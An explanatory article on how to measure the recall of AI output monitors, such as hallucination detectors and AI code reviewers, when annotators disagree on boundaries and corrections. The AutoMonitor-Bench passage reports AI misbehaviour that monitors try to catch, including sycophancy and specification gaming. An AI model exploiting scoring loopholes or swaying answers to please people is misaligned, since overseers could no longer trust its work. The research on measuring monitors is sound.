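# Measuring the recall of AI output monitors when an item has several valid flags or corrections

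## What recall means for a monitor, and how one item can have several right answers

An AI output monitor reads what an AI system has produced and flags problems or proposes corrections. It may be a small classifier, a large language model with written instructions, or a reviewing tool that can open files and run code. Recall is the share of real problems that the monitor catches. Evaluators compute it by comparing the monitor's flags with labels made by people. Real output often contains several problems that people would mark in different ways, which complicates the comparison.

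Monitors differ in what they look for and how precisely they locate it. A content-moderation classifier checks whether a text breaks a policy. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier built by OpenAI that predicts whether a text falls into any of eight categories, including self-harm and hateful content. Newer classifiers work similarly. The model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) assesses either a user's query or an assistant's response and assigns a safety category. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) labels a response safe or unsafe and can list the categories it violates.

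A detector of unsupported statements compares an AI system's answer with the evidence the system had when it wrote the answer. The task in *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) is to flag the parts of a finished answer that the evidence does not support, whether that evidence is a document, source code or the output of a software tool. Researchers usually call these parts hallucinations.

An AI code reviewer reads a proposed code change, known as a pull request, and comments on the bugs it finds, sometimes suggesting a fix. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's reviewer as "a practical output monitor". In October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

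An item is one unit of output given to the monitor, such as an answer or a code change. A problem is one distinct fault in an item. A flag is the monitor's claim that an item, or a marked part of it, has a problem. A correction is a proposed replacement for the faulty part. The reference set is the set of human labels or corrections that evaluators use to score the monitor.

### The basic measures

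*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tests a detector on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which human annotators marked unsupported passages. The detector gave one verdict per answer, and comparing those verdicts with the annotations gives four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

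| | Annotators marked unsupported content | Annotators marked none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flagged the answer | 740 true positives | 176 false positives | 916 |
| Detector left it alone | 203 false negatives | 1,581 true negatives | 1,784 |
| Total | 943 | 1,757 | 2,700 |

A true positive is a faulty item that the monitor flags, a false positive is a flagged item that has no fault, and a false negative is a faulty item that the monitor misses. Recall is the share of faulty items that the monitor flags, here 740 / (740 + 203) = 78.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 740 / (740 + 176) = 80.8%. These figures come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

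Neither measure uses true negatives, which matters when problems are rare. Markov's team found self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about self-harm on 99.96% of those prompts, but its recall would be zero.

The F-score combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the detector in the table scores 79.6%. F0.5, which sets β to 0.5, favours precision. The same detector scores 80.3% on it because its precision is slightly higher than its recall. The choice of β can reverse a ranking. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of security scanners, recommends F3, which favours recall, on the grounds that a missed vulnerability is far more dangerous than a false alarm. Under F3, a scanner that finds 90% of vulnerabilities at 30% precision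 scores 75%, and one that finds 40% at 90% precision scores 42%. Under F0.5, the same two scanners score 35% and 72%.

Recall also depends on the decision threshold, the score at which a monitor raises a flag. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a second model to check the flagged answers claim by claim. The model estimated the probability that the source supported each claim and flagged the claim if that probability was below a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.10, it caught 78.9% of 1,206 unsupported claims at a precision of 46.4%. With the cut-off at 0.90, recall rose to 91.0% and precision fell to 33.1%, because the model caught 146 more unsupported claims but also raised 1,119 more false flags.

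Operators of moderation classifiers usually accept lower recall to avoid blocking harmless traffic. They set the threshold so that the false-positive rate, the share of clean items that the monitor flags, stays very small. Recall can fall sharply as a result. One classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores are zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. When false positives are limited to 1%, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall. Code reviewers built on language models may have no numerical threshold. Trębacz and colleagues control theirs with written guidelines, which range from reporting only the most certain and critical bugs to sharing as many findings as possible. They chose a setting with somewhat lower recall because developers stop using a noisy reviewer.

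Evaluators can count problems instead of items. A true positive is then a caught problem and a false negative is a missed one, so recall and precision keep their meaning. The false-positive rate is harder to define because it depends on the number of places where a problem could have occurred but didn't, and an answer has no fixed number of such places.

### Measured recall and true recall

All of these calculations treat the human labels as the truth. Measured recall is the share of problems in the reference set that the monitor gets credit for catching. True recall is the share of all valid problems that it catches, labelled or not. Suppose a batch of answers contains 100 valid problems and annotators labelled 60 of them. A monitor catches 45 of the labelled problems and 10 of the 40 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall is 45/60, or 75%, and its true recall is 55%. If it had caught 36 of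 the unlabelled problems, its true recall would have been 81%, but its measured recall would still have been 75%.

Code review shows the gap in practice. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. The best systems found about a third of these defects, which is their "known-defect detection rate". A pull request may also contain defects that nobody labelled, and a reviewer that reports one gets no credit for it in this rate. The comment is instead counted as a valid suggestion, along with advice on style. The true recall of the best systems could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

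OpenAI's test of its own reviewer has a similar limit. Trębacz's team at OpenAI measured recall on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. This set probably favours the kinds of bug that AI reviewers already find. The team also acknowledges that the test cannot establish whether new findings are correct.

Labels can also be wrong. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini found 7,542 of 10,066 labelled passages (74.9%) at least in part. The error analysis attributes 64% of the passages it missed entirely to human labelling error. Removing those passages from the reference set would raise measured recall to about 89%, on the generous assumption that every passage the detector found was labelled correctly.

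### Four situations in one short answer

Even careful annotators can produce different labels for the same item. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise this invented notice:

> Harbour Street Library reopens on 4 May after roof repairs. Membership costs adults £5 a year and is free for children. The ground floor has a new reading room for children.

The assistant answers:

> The library reopens on 6 May. Membership is free for everyone. It is a lovely place to take children.

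The answer contains at least two problems, the date and the price. A monitor that flags only the date has caught one of the two, a recall of 50%, but a test with a single verdict per item would score it as fully correct. If the annotator recorded only the price, the correct flag on the date counts as a false positive and measured recall falls to zero. Items with many problems are common in some fields. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that steer coding agents and collected 1,962 human concerns from 468 pull requests, about four per request.

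The date is one problem with several valid boundaries. One annotator might mark "6", another "6 May" and a third the whole sentence, all for the same mistake. *Enoki* (2026) reports that annotators often mark a phrase that contains the error rather than the smallest wrong part. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) measured how often such differences occur in a dataset where several people had annotated each of 154 AI outputs. It compared 6,280 pairs of annotations in which both people had marked something but not the same text. In 22.3% of the pairs, one person's marks lay inside the other's. Whether a flag on "6" catches a problem labelled "6 May" depends on the rule for matching flags to labels.

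The price problem has several valid corrections. "Membership is free for children" would repair the sentence, and so would "Adults pay £5 a year". A test that accepts only one reference wording would reject the other. In a real case from the repair experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, an AI answer claimed that a woman had been arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. One method deleted the claim, another replaced it with the source's sentence about the prison term, and a third rewrote it as "She could face 15 years in prison." All three remove the unsupported date, though deletion also loses a true statement. In the instruction-file study, Yang and colleagues gave an AI reviewer credit for raising the same concern as a human even when it proposed a different fix. This is a sensible way to score flags, but it doesn't test whether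 the fix would work.

The fourth difficulty is that annotators may disagree on whether there is a problem at all, as they might with the last sentence of the library answer. The notice mentions a children's reading room but contains no praise for the library, so one annotator might call the sentence unsupported and another might accept it as a harmless opinion. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and AI responses. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. If the second person were a monitor and the first person's labels the reference set, recall could not exceed 103/161, or 64%. Experts disagree too. When three developers labelled 60 code-review comments for Pereira and colleagues, pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. Markov's team reduced disagreement with detailed instructions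 and regular calibration sessions, but still describes the boundaries between its categories as "inherently subjective".

Evaluators who have labels from several annotators can use them in different ways:

- **Majority:** a label enters the reference set if more than half of the annotators gave it.
- **Union:** a label enters the reference set if at least one annotator gave it.
- **Best match:** evaluators score the monitor against each annotator's labels separately and keep the highest score.

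When the three markings of the date are compared character by character, the majority reference is "6 May" and the union is the whole sentence. Under best match, a monitor can earn full credit by matching any of the three markings. If only one annotator in three objects to the "lovely place" sentence, the majority reference omits it, while the union counts it as a problem the monitor should catch. An even number of annotators can also tie. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people judged each sampled AI response against a safety rule, and a five-to-five split produced no majority label.

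### One yes-or-no label per item

Asking only whether an item contains a problem avoids the questions of boundaries and corrections. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test language models as monitors of AI misbehaviour. The benchmark has 3,010 items in pairs, with one misbehaving and one benign response for each task. The misbehaviour falls into three groups: safety and permission violations; sycophancy and bias, in which a misleading cue sways the model; and specification gaming, in which the model exploits a loophole in the task or its scoring.

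The team reports a miss rate, FN / (TP + FN), which equals one minus recall, and a false-alarm rate, FP / (FP + TN), also called the false-positive rate. Across 22 models, miss rates ran from below 0.1 to about 0.7, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Prompt changes often lowered one rate while raising the other. When Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had to quote evidence for each accusation, its miss rate fell from 0.15 to 0.07 and its false-alarm rate rose from 0.36 to 0.58. One smaller model, Qwen3-14B, improved slightly on both. The team chose most of the models for their low running costs, and newer ones have since replaced many of them, so the trade-off is more informative than the exact rates.

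Half of the items are misbehaviour by design, a far higher share than in normal use. If one item in a hundred were bad, Gemini-2.5-Flash with the simpler prompt would catch 85 of the 100 bad items in a batch of 10,000, but it would also flag about 3,560 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

Yang and colleagues did not test whether monitors can locate the misbehaviour. They explain that datasets with fully trustworthy labels do not exist, and that they chose a yes-or-no question "to minimize annotation ambiguity" and keep the test reproducible. They add that real-world monitoring is not inherently binary. Their results also suggest that some misbehaviour may have no single location to mark. Requiring monitors to quote evidence helped less with sycophancy than with safety violations, possibly because biased reasoning can run through a whole response.

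A monitor that answers "yes" to the simpler question for the wrong reason still scores a true positive. The simpler question also leaves room for disagreement about whether a problem exists. For specification gaming, a response counted as misbehaviour only if two experts agreed, so the test left out contested cases. For general questions about harmful requests, the labels came from an older dataset in which people had chosen the better of two responses. Those choices show which response people liked less, but that response may contain no misbehaviour.

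## Deciding when a flag matches a label

When a monitor points to particular faults instead of answering yes or no, evaluators have to decide whether to count whole items, separate problems, marked stretches of text (spans) or steps in an argument. They also need a rule for when a flag and a label refer to the same problem. Either choice can change recall by tens of percentage points, even though the monitor's output stays the same.

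### Items, problems and spans

Counting by item usually gives higher recall, because one correct flag credits the monitor with the whole item. In the study of agent instruction files, Yang and colleagues ran three AI reviewers on 446 pull requests in which people had raised 1,912 concerns. Together, the reviewers raised 132 of those concerns (6.9%). For 99 of the pull requests (22.2%), they raised at least one. An evaluator could report either percentage as the reviewers' combined recall.

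Scores usually fall again when the monitor has to mark the faulty words. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, scored the same detectors by item and by span. Their benchmark contains answers an AI assistant wrote after calling a software tool, such as a search engine, and most of its labels mark words that the tool's output contradicts or does not support. ModernBERT-large, a small model they trained for the task, had an F-score of 93.6 out of 100 by item and 64.7 by span. The span score covers only answers where the detector named the right type of error, so the drop comes from marking the wrong words, not from missing faulty answers.

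The unit of scoring can also change which detector looks better. A Qwen3.5-2B model trained on RAGTruth scored higher than GPT-4o by item (72.0 to 65.0) but lower by span (44.3 to 65.8).

When an answer leaves out something the user needed, there are no faulty words to mark, so a recall figure based on spans does not count the omission. Omissions account for 1,321 of the 6,354 faulty answers (21%) in the ToolHACE test set, and for 33% of the faulty answers that Ivanov's team collected from small models in ordinary use of the tools.

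People, too, find spans harder to mark than sentences. For *Enoki*, two annotators checked automatic labels on 100 long answers. Against the final human labels, the automatic labels had an F-score of 0.867 by sentence and 0.569 by span. But the two annotators agreed only moderately on which characters to mark (a kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so part of the lower span score is probably due to uncertain span boundaries in the human labels.

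### The first false step

In a chain of reasoning, one mistake can make every later step wrong, so counting each wrong step would count the same problem many times. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, avoid this by labelling only the first step that makes a false claim. Trying an approach and dropping it counts as an error only if a false statement is made along the way. The team chose the first false step over the most damaging one because finding the most damaging step would require a second, less reliable judgment about what caused the final result.

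Three AI models each answered 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. According to the final labels, which drew on physicists and on a debate between AI models, 107 of the solutions contained an error. Eight models then monitored the solutions without access to the correct answers. On average, they flagged 61.9% of the faulty solutions but named the right step in only 26.1%. They named a later step in 20.9% and an earlier one in 14.7%.

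Giving the monitors the correct answer raised recall by item to 83.6%, but the share with the right step rose only to 37.9%. A monitor that has the correct answer can flag a solution because its final answer is wrong, without finding the error that caused it. The correct answer did not measurably improve recall on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite faulty reasoning.

This scoring counts at most one caught error per solution. A flag on a later step counts as a failure even if that step contains a second error, so the result does not measure the share of all errors that a monitor would find.

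People also find it hard to agree on the exact step. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on where the first one was. Allowing a difference of one step raised the second figure to 64%. Giving monitors the same leeway raised their average score when they did not have the correct answer by 11.1 percentage points, but a monitor that placed the same number of flags at random would have gained 13.6 points. After a correction for chance, the strict and lenient scores were almost identical (0.199 and 0.201). Any looser matching rule makes chance matches more likely, so evaluators should check how much random flags would gain from it.

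### Averaging over items or over problems

Suppose a monitor reviews two answers. One is the library answer from the previous section, with a wrong date and a wrong price, and the monitor catches both. The other is a long report with eight problems, of which it catches two. There are three defensible figures for its recall:

- **By item, with credit for any catch:** 2 of 2 items, or 100%.
- **Averaged over items:** (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5%.
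- **Averaged over problems:** 4 of 10 problems, or 40%.

Researchers call the second figure a macro-average and the third a micro-average. The macro-average gives each answer equal weight, however many faults it contains. The micro-average estimates the chance that the monitor catches a fault picked at random, so a few answers with many faults can dominate it. Estimating how many faults the monitor will miss requires the micro-average.

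Recall on an item without problems is zero divided by zero, so evaluators computing a macro-average have to leave such items out or adopt a convention for scoring them. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems marked false statements in AI-written text about images. On an item where no annotator had marked anything, a system got full credit for marking nothing and no credit otherwise. Such items made up 15.5% to 25.5% of the test set, depending on the language. The systems marked nothing on 30.7% to 46.0% of items. An average score in this competition therefore combines skill at locating errors with credit for marking nothing, and the organisers suggest that future evaluations measure the two separately.

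### One flag that covers several labels

Evaluators must also decide whether one flag can match more than one label. Suppose an annotator labelled "6 May" and "free for everyone" in the library answer as two problems, and the monitor raises a single flag that runs from "6 May" to "everyone". Recall is 50% under one-to-one matching, where each flag can match at most one label, and 100% if a flag can match several.

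DetEval, a metric for finding text in images that Belikova and Rykov adapted to spans, is one compromise between the two. It accepts a group of labels if the flag covers at least 80% of each label and the labels together fill at least 40% of the flag. Each label in an accepted group earns 0.8 of a point. Here the labels fill 22 of the flag's 38 characters, or 58%, so recall is 80%.

The reverse case affects precision. If the monitor flags "6" and "May" separately and the label is "6 May", it has caught the problem under either rule, but one-to-one matching leaves one flag unmatched and counts it as a false positive.

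One-to-one matching is the safer choice when a monitor can raise broad flags. If a flag could match any number of labels and its length did not matter, a monitor could reach 100% recall by flagging every answer in full. However, one-to-one matching can be too harsh when one comment clearly describes two faults, which is common in code review.

### Matching by position

When flags and labels are both stretches of text, software can compare their positions. The table shows four possible flags on the wrong date, scored against the label "6 May".

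| Flag | Identical boundaries | Intersection over union | Intersection over union of at least 0.5 | Flag lies inside label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | no | 0.20 | no | yes |
| "6 May" | yes | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| "on 6 May" | no | 0.63 | yes | no |
| "The library reopens on 6 May." | no | 0.17 | no | no |

**Identical boundaries.** A flag matches only if it starts and ends at the same characters as the label. Applying this rule takes no judgment, and a flag that partly overlaps the label by chance gets no credit. But the rule also rejects three flags in the table that would lead a reader straight to the mistake.

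**Character overlap.** Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much the flagged and labelled text have in common. If A is the set of flagged characters and B the set of labelled ones, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The flag "on 6 May" shares five characters with the label, and the two together cover eight, so the IoU is 5/8. Character F1 is a similar measure, 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), and is 0.77 for the same flag. Both measures penalize flagging too much as well as too little, so neither is a recall. Character recall is |A ∩ B| / |B|, which is 100% for the flag on the whole sentence.

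Overlap measures usually pool all the marked characters in an item, which gives long labels more weight. If an answer has one label of 100 characters and another of five, a monitor that catches only the long one has a character recall of 95% and a problem recall of 50%. The short label may well mark the more serious problem, such as a wrong dose or date.

To count problems, evaluators can set a threshold that turns the overlap into a hit or a miss. With a threshold of 0.5, "on 6 May" is a hit and "6" is a miss. The required overlap can also differ for the flag and the label. When DetEval compares one flag with one label, it requires the flag to cover 80% of the label, but only 40% of the flag has to lie inside the label. This makes a flag that is too long more likely to count as a hit than one that is too short.

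**Containment.** Belikova and Rykov propose a rule that leans the other way. A flag is correct if it lies entirely inside a label, and a label counts as found if it contains at least one flag. With P as the set of flags and G as the set of labels, recall and precision are:

R<sub>cov</sub> = (labels in G that contain at least one flag) / |G|

P<sub>cov</sub> = (flags in P that lie inside at least one label) / |P|

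Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A monitor loses no points for flagging only the error when the annotator labeled the phrase around it, but a flag that extends even one character beyond the label does not match.

### The same human marks under different rules

Belikova and Rykov tested these rules on the 154 AI outputs whose annotations they had compared in pairs. The outputs come from the English test set of Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in marking false statements in AI-written answers. Together, the outputs have 1,665 sets of marks, about 11 per output.

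The researchers left out one annotator at a time and scored that person's marks as if a monitor had produced them. The reference was either the characters that most of the remaining annotators had marked or the characters that at least one of them had marked. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the human marks with a single character inside each labelled span. The table gives averages over examples.

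| Measure | Majority reference | Union reference | One character per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact F1 (identical boundaries) | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| DetEval | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.014 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The first two columns show scores for the same human marks. Moving from the majority to the union makes the reference longer, and Span Coverage F1 rises from 0.410 to 0.750 because a longer reference is more likely to contain someone's marks. Exact F1 falls to 0.071 because one person's marks rarely have the same boundaries as everyone's marks combined. DetEval also falls, because few people mark 80% of what about ten others marked between them. Character overlap changes less.

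The one-character test shows the weakness of containment. The single characters cover only 3.1% of the labelled text on average but get a perfect Span Coverage F1. A monitor could get the same score by flagging one letter of every false statement, which would do little to help a reader work out what is wrong. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside character F1 or IoU.

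*Enoki*, which shares both authors with the Mycelium study, reports a gain of 8.0 points in Span Coverage F1 on Mu-SHROOM over the strongest earlier detector. Its method deliberately marks the smallest piece of text that the evidence doesn't support. Users may want this, but a reader can't tell from a gain in Span Coverage F1 alone whether detection improved or the marks got shorter.

The choice of average also matters here. When the reference changed from majority to union, character IoU averaged over examples fell from 0.561 to 0.462, but IoU calculated from the pooled counts of all examples barely changed (0.455 to 0.461).

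### Annotators who score below a system

A team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, ranked first on average across Mu-SHROOM's 14 languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that team members also labelled the English validation set by hand, and that their marks had an average IoU of 0.43 with the official labels. The best individual labeller reached 0.48, and the team's best system reached 0.57.

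The comparison does not establish the "better-than-human accuracy" that the team claims for its approach. The official labels also came from people, so the scores measure how closely each system or annotator followed those people's habits. The team had tuned the best system's prompt on the validation set, training on one half and testing on the other, which probably taught the system where the official annotators tended to start and end a marked span. The team's own annotators had no such training. Huang and colleagues suspect that these annotators also worked from different guidelines and lacked the exact source texts.

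The leave-one-annotator-out test supports this explanation. Mu-SHROOM's official annotators had an IoU of 0.561 with the majority of their colleagues, well above the UCSC annotators' 0.43 and close to the best system's 0.57. The two studies used different parts of the data, so the comparison is rough. Still, a monitor with an IoU of about 0.57 may miss few false statements and differ from the annotators mainly in where it draws the boundaries.

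A system can have a low overlap score even when it detects false facts reasonably well, as another of the team's systems shows. It broke each answer into facts, checked them against a network of facts built from web sources, and then asked a language model to find the words that had stated each false fact. The team inspected the results and found that the checking worked reasonably well, but the last step often marked the wrong words. The system's IoU was 0.23, while a simpler system that copied out the unsupported text directly scored 0.55. The gap would have been smaller on a test that counted false facts.

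Because its own annotators disagreed so much, the team also introduced MaxIoU, which applies the best-match rule to IoU:

MaxIoU = max<sub>i</sub> |A ∩ B<sub>i</sub>| / |A ∪ B<sub>i</sub>|

Here A is the system's set of marked characters and B<sub>i</sub> is the set from annotator i. One of the three markings of the library date covered only "6", so a flag on "6" has a MaxIoU of 1, although its IoU with the majority reference, "6 May", is 0.20.

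MaxIoU handles boundaries better than missed problems. It picks one annotator for the whole item, so if someone marked only the date in the library answer, a monitor that also marked only the date would get a perfect score, even if other annotators had labelled the price. The score can also rise simply because more people have labelled the item. This problem affects corrections too, and the next section discusses it.

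### Soft labels

Evaluators can also keep every annotator's vote instead of combining the marks into one reference. A soft label scores each character by the share of annotators who marked it. In the three markings of the library date, "6" gets 3/3, "May" gets 2/3, the rest of the sentence gets 1/3, and all other text gets zero.

Both SHROOM competitions use soft labels. In one published example from SHROOM-Visions, nine characters have a value of 0.33 and the next 76 have 0.67, as would happen if one annotator started marking slightly earlier than another. A majority label would remove the nine characters, and a union would treat them the same as text that every annotator marked.

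Systems in these competitions give each character a probability of being part of a false statement. The organisers compare the probabilities with the soft labels using Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the two lists rank the characters. A monitor gets a perfect score on the library date if it ranks "6" highest, "May" next, the rest of the sentence below that and all other text last. That ranking gets the same score whether the probability for "6" is 0.9 or 0.09. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would flag the date with 0.9 but not with 0.09, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee high recall.

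A system that matches annotators' votes well may not match a single reference well. Huang and colleagues combined five systems, treating each as an annotator with a vote. Compared with single systems, the combination raised the correlation by 5% on average across the 14 languages but generally lowered IoU by a similar amount.

The two competitions also report an IoU, but Mu-SHROOM scores systems against the majority reference and SHROOM-Visions against the union. The best systems in SHROOM-Visions averaged an IoU of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.58 across four languages. That 0.51 cannot be compared with UCSC's 0.57 because the references and the tasks differ.

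Small differences within one competition can be unreliable too. Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the SHROOM-Visions test set to see how stable the rankings were. The top English system's rank had a 95% interval from 1st to 10th on a version of the correlation that also checks the type of error.

### Matching by meaning

When a monitor writes comments, their position doesn't reliably show whether they match a label. Two reviewers can describe the same fault in different places, or comment on the same line for opposite reasons. A person or a model therefore has to judge whether the comments mean the same thing.

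In their study of instruction files, Yang and colleagues used two human judges to decide whether an AI review had caught a concern raised by a human. It counted as caught only if a judge could quote a continuous passage from the AI review that raised "the same concern in the same direction". The wording could differ, but praise or a neutral description did not count.

The condition about direction made a difference in one pull request for a Microsoft Azure project. A human reviewer objected that an instruction file mentioned a folder that did not exist. OpenCode, one of the AI reviewers, commented on the same folder reference but listed it among the file's strengths. The judges' rule counted this as a miss, though a rule based on position would probably have counted it as a catch.

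Requiring a quotation also makes the decision easier to check. Without one, a judge might give credit for a general remark such as "check that the paths are correct", which could match dozens of specific concerns. Requiring the quotation to be continuous prevents judges from piecing together a match from unrelated parts of a long review.

Under this rule, OpenCode caught 75 of the 1,912 concerns (3.9%), Claude Code caught 62 (3.2%) and Codex caught 25 (1.3%). A stricter, independent round of judging lowered these figures to 3.5%, 2.9% and 1.2%. The strictness of the judges therefore explains little of the low recall, at least within the range the study tried.

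The kind of concern probably explains more of the misses. Many of the human comments depended on knowing the project. The largest category was missing content, and OpenCode caught 27 of its 648 concerns. The three tools together caught one of the 146 complaints that an instruction was too trivial to include. The concerns that all three tools missed were often worth raising, since pull request authors acted on 71% of those with a known outcome. That percentage is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had treated an author's response as evidence that a concern was valid. Some misses also reflect cursory reviews. About a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and dismissed the change in a sentence without discussing the instructions.

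The tools got no credit for valid concerns that no human had raised, so these figures measure only how well the tools reproduce what human reviewers wrote.

Matching by meaning works only if each flag and each reference label includes a description of the error as well as its location. If a monitor highlights "6 May" without comment, the problem could be the date or its format, and a judge would have to guess which.

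## Scoring against several sets of labels or corrections

When several people label the same item, evaluators need a rule for combining their labels as well as a matching rule. The choice of combining rule can change recall as much as the choice of matching rule.

Suppose two annotators check an AI-written report. Annotator A marks problems a and b, and annotator B marks problems b, c, d, e and f. A monitor flags a and b.

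| Rule | Calculation | Recall | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's labels only | 2 of 2 | 100% | How much of what A marked did the monitor find? |
| B's labels only | 1 of 5 | 20% | How much of what B marked did it find? |
| Average | (100% + 20%) / 2 | 60% | How much would it find, on average, of what a randomly chosen annotator marked? |
| Pooled labels | 3 of 7 | 43% | How likely is it to find a label drawn at random from everyone's labels? |
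| Union | 2 of 6 | 33% | How much did it find of what anyone marked? |
| Majority | 1 of 1 | 100% | How much did it find of what more than half of the annotators marked? |
| Best match | higher of 100% and 20% | 100% | How fully did it find what its closest annotator marked? |

If all six marks identify real problems, the monitor has missed four and 33% is the right figure. If c to f are only B's preferences, the right figure is 100%. Someone has to judge whether c to f are real problems before choosing between the two figures. Averaging the two figures avoids that judgment by treating both annotators as equally reliable, while pooling the labels gives more weight to B, who marked more.

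Best match can favour the annotator who marked least, because a short list is easier to complete. Suppose a second monitor flags b, c, d and e. It finds twice as many of the marked problems as the first monitor, and its recall against the union is 67%. But it flags one of A's two labels and four of B's five, so best match gives it 80%, while the first monitor gets 100%. The first monitor still scores higher if the closest annotator is chosen by F-score instead of recall. With β = 1, it scores 1.00 against A, and the second monitor scores 0.89 against B.

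The effect is strongest when an annotator marks nothing. If a monitor gets full credit for flagging nothing when the reference is empty, as in SHROOM-Visions, best-match scoring gives it a perfect score on that item, whatever the other annotators marked.

### Adding another annotator

Under some scoring rules, adding annotators can lower the score of a monitor that hasn't changed, even though it should make the test more reliable. Klinger, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out which rules do this for GLEU in *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction*. GLEU scores a corrected text by the short word sequences it shares with a reference correction. Best match takes the highest score against any reference, so adding a reference can never lower it. An average falls whenever the new reference gives a lower score than the existing average.

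The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to correct essays in Czech, Estonian and Ukrainian. Its output on the Ukrainian essays scored 0.633 against one reference. With a second reference, the same output scored 0.612 under the average and 0.649 under best match. The output scored 0.693 when the team merged the word sequences of both references into one.

Merging references can lower recall, although Klinger and colleagues show that it cannot lower GLEU. Recall divides by the number of labels, which grows as references are added, whereas GLEU divides by the number of word sequences in the output, which stays the same. In the example above, adding B's labels to A's lowers recall from 100% to 33%, while precision stays at 100%. Recall figures based on a union are therefore comparable only if the same number of people labelled each test set, and labelled it equally thoroughly.

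A union of corrections can count the same problem twice. If B marks a problem that A did not, the monitor has another problem to find, but if B only corrects the same problem differently, there is still one problem to fix. A test that required both valid corrections of the price in the library answer would cap recall at 50%, because the monitor can put only one replacement there. Evaluators of corrections therefore usually treat references as alternatives and use best match.

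### Ten people correcting the same essays

Researchers have measured these effects longest in grammatical error correction, where software rewrites a text to remove mistakes in grammar, spelling and word choice. Most of these studies used text written by language learners, not AI systems. The same arithmetic applies to monitors of AI output, but the percentages may differ. A wrong date in an AI answer usually has one valid correction, while a confusing explanation or a software bug may have more valid corrections than a misused preposition.

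Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native speakers of British English correct the same 50 essays (1,312 sentences) by 25 students at the National University of Singapore. The annotators worked from the same instructions, but their edit counts ranged from 2,391 to 5,560. In a sentence that began "To put it in the nutshell", eight annotators changed "the" to "a", one rewrote the phrase as "In summary" and one left it unchanged. All ten corrected versions of the full sentence were different.

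Bryant and Ng then scored the output of the University of Cambridge's system against each annotator's corrections separately. The system had won a 2014 competition on these essays. The table shows three of the ten results.

| Annotator | Edits by the annotator | System's precision | System's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (most edits) | 5,560 | 39.6% | 14.1% |
| A3 | 3,317 | 35.2% | 20.3% |
| A7 (fewest edits) | 2,391 | 25.0% | 19.6% |

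Across all ten annotators, the system's recall ranged from 14.1% to 20.3%. It was lowest against A1, even though the system matched roughly 780 of A1's edits and 470 of A7's (recall multiplied by the number of edits). A1 made so many more edits that the matches were a smaller share of them. A single annotator's thoroughness can therefore change a system's recall by almost half.

When a text has corrections from several annotators, the scoring software for these competitions goes through the sentences in order and picks, for each one, the annotator whose corrections give the highest F-score for the text so far (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2013, *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*). ERRANT, a widely used alternative, picks for each sentence the annotator whose corrections give the highest F0.5 for that sentence, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Grammatical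 Error Correction* (2025).

Bryant and Ng used this kind of scoring to measure what each extra annotator adds. They used every possible group of one to nine annotators as the reference and averaged the results. They also scored each annotator outside the group as if that person were a system, to see how well a person would do. The scores are F0.5 out of 100, and AMU is another system from the 2014 competition.

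| Annotators in the reference | Human | Cambridge | Cambridge / human | AMU | AMU / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% | 24.2 | 53% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% | 33.5 | 59% |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 72% | 43.8 | 65% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% | 49.3 | 68% |

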